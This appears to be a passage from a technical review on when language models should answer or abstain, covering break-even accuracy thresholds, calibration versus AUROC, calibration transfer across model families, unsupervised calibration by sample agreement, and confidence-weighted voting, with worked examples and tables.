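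Whether to answer depends on the cost of an error. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that answering is worthwhile only above a break-even accuracy, and that benchmarks should score abstentions separately from errors. Suppose a correct answer is worth $G$, a wrong one costs $L$, and not answering is worth $v$. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, answering has an expected value of $pG - (1-p)L$. This exceeds $v$ when $p$ is above

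$$p^* = \frac{L + v}{G + L}$$

If a correct answer is worth 1, an error −4 and abstaining 0, a model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 4/5 = 0.8. If the model can hand the question to a person who always answers correctly, and doing so subtracts 0.6, then not answering is worth 0.4 and the threshold rises to 0.88. On a benchmark that gives zero for both errors and abstentions, the threshold is zero, so a model should always guess.

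Now suppose two models answer 1,000 questions each, and a detector assigns the same confidence values to both sets of answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 430 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 170 | 120 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 70 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 10 |

The confidence values are perfectly calibrated for model A but too high for model B. With a value of 1 for each correct answer and a cost of 4 for each error, the totals are:

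| Rule | Total value, model A | Total value, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 125 | −850 |
| Answer at 0.6 or above | 325 | −500 |
| Answer at 0.8 or above | 425 | −50 |
| Answer at 0.9 or above | 375 | 150 |

The calculated threshold of 0.8 gives the best result for model A, but for model B it is worse than never answering. The detector's AUROC is 0.79 for model A and 0.80 for model B, so comparing AUROCs would not reveal the problem.

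AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't determine the error rate at a given abstention threshold. That rate also depends on how often answers at each score are correct. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that a stricter threshold can't increase the error rate among the answers given, as long as less confident answers are never more likely to be correct. Model B's error rate follows this pattern, falling from 31% at a threshold of 0.6 to 21% at 0.8 and 14% at 0.9.

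A good ranking can be enough when the number of answers to review is fixed, because choosing which ones to check requires only the order of the scores. A person with time to check 300 of model B's answers can take the 300 with the lowest confidence, which contain 220 of the model's 370 errors.

The choice of which error rate to control also matters. With model A and a threshold of 0.8, the system gives 55 wrong answers, which is 5.5% of all questions but 7.9% of the 700 it answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that conformal abstention, a method with a statistical guarantee, controls the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. Users see only the answers given, so the error rate they experience may be higher than the guarantee suggests.

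### When the confidence value is not a probability

A model's verbalized confidence is a poor substitute for a measured error rate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that verbalized confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 across four models, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for calibrated token probabilities.

A model's decision to abstain can carry information about correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran gave four reasoning models the chance to abstain after they had answered questions from four datasets. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the models abstained more often when their answer had been wrong. But letting a model decide for itself does not ensure that its threshold for abstaining matches how serious an error would be.

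Averaging verbalized confidence with self-consistency improves the ranking but does not produce a probability. Suppose two samples give different answers, each with a stated confidence of 0.9. Each answer has a self-consistency of 0.5, so its average score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. But if the question has one correct answer, picking between the two at random gives at most a 50% chance of being right. Del and colleagues reported AUROC instead of calibration error because neither score has a reliable scale.

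Thresholds are easier to set when the questions and the model stay the same. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on half of a test set and measured how often the system abstained on the other half. These rates differed from their targets by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. This result does not show that the thresholds can control how often the system's answers are wrong.

Changing the model can break the calibration. Althoubi fitted the six-signal classifier on each of three model families and applied it to all three. The table shows calibration error followed by AUROC, on benchmarks not used for fitting:

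| Fitted on | Applied to Gemma-3 | Applied to Olmo-3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148 / 0.819 | 0.343 / 0.837 | 0.142 / 0.728 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264 / 0.813 | 0.097 / 0.870 | 0.152 / 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189 / 0.806 | 0.097 / 0.864 | 0.099 / 0.843 |

On Olmo-3, the classifier fitted on Gemma-3 had a calibration error of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the one fitted on Olmo-3 itself. AUROC fell much less, from 0.870 to 0.837. Calibration sometimes transfers, though: the classifier fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own. The results don't show whether the Gemma-3 classifier was too confident, which would let too many errors through, or too cautious, which would withhold too many correct answers.

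The usual remedy is to recalibrate with labeled answers from the new model. With 200 answers in a confidence group and accuracy near 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. That is small enough to detect that model B's accuracy in the 0.85 group is really 60%, but too large to reliably distinguish 85% from 82%.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses agreement between samples in place of labels. The method generates two answers to each of many questions and records whether they match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but the match rate over questions with similar scores estimates how often the model repeats such answers. If 700 out of 1,000 answers with a token-probability score near 0.9 match a second sample, the method converts that score to 0.7. After this calibration,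 each new question needs only one answer.

This method improved calibration across nine reasoning models and five tasks. However, its formal guarantee covers the probability that the model repeats an answer, not that the answer is correct. If only 500 of the 1,000 answers were correct, a confidence of 0.7 would match the repetition rate but exceed the accuracy by 0.2. This kind of gap arises when a model makes the same error repeatedly.

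### Choosing among the outputs

Instead of withholding an answer, a system could use confidence to choose a better one. Weighted voting counts each sample's vote in proportion to a confidence score $w_i$:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} w_i$$

If eight samples split six to two, the two minority votes need more than three times the majority's average weight to win. When most scores lie between 0.7 and 0.95, this can't happen.

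Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain voting had the same outcome in 98.5% of cases. In the rest, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, which implies an overall gain of about 0.2 percentage points. The results do not rule out a small benefit, but a gain of that size would rarely matter. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

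*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) reports a somewhat more favorable result for an earlier method, CISC, which matched the accuracy of plain voting with over 40% fewer samples on average. CISC weights votes by P(true) and rescales the weights, which can increase the differences between them. Matching a vote with fewer samples is also a different goal from beating it with the same number, so both findings could be true.

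Picking the most confident sample ignores how often the samples agree, and it tends to work worse than voting. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), with 16 samples per TriviaQA question, the most confident sample was right 77.75% of the time, compared with 78.59% for majority voting and 79.05% for weighted voting. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a larger gap with 256 traces, where the same certainty score gave 79.63% accuracy as a voting weight but 73.85% when used to select one trace.

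On TriviaQA, a perfect selector would have reached 87.19%, so the samples often contained a correct answer that voting missed. Wang and colleagues suggest that RACE could choose the most reliable output, but they leave this for future work. RACE would have to treat each output in turn as the main one. With six outputs, that means comparing 30 ordered pairs of chains instead of five, but generating no extra traces.

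A system can also use confidence to choose which model answers a question. Ding tested one that routed questions among three sizes of model. According to Althoubi, it scored 0.36, compared with 0.40 for sending every question to the mid-sized model.
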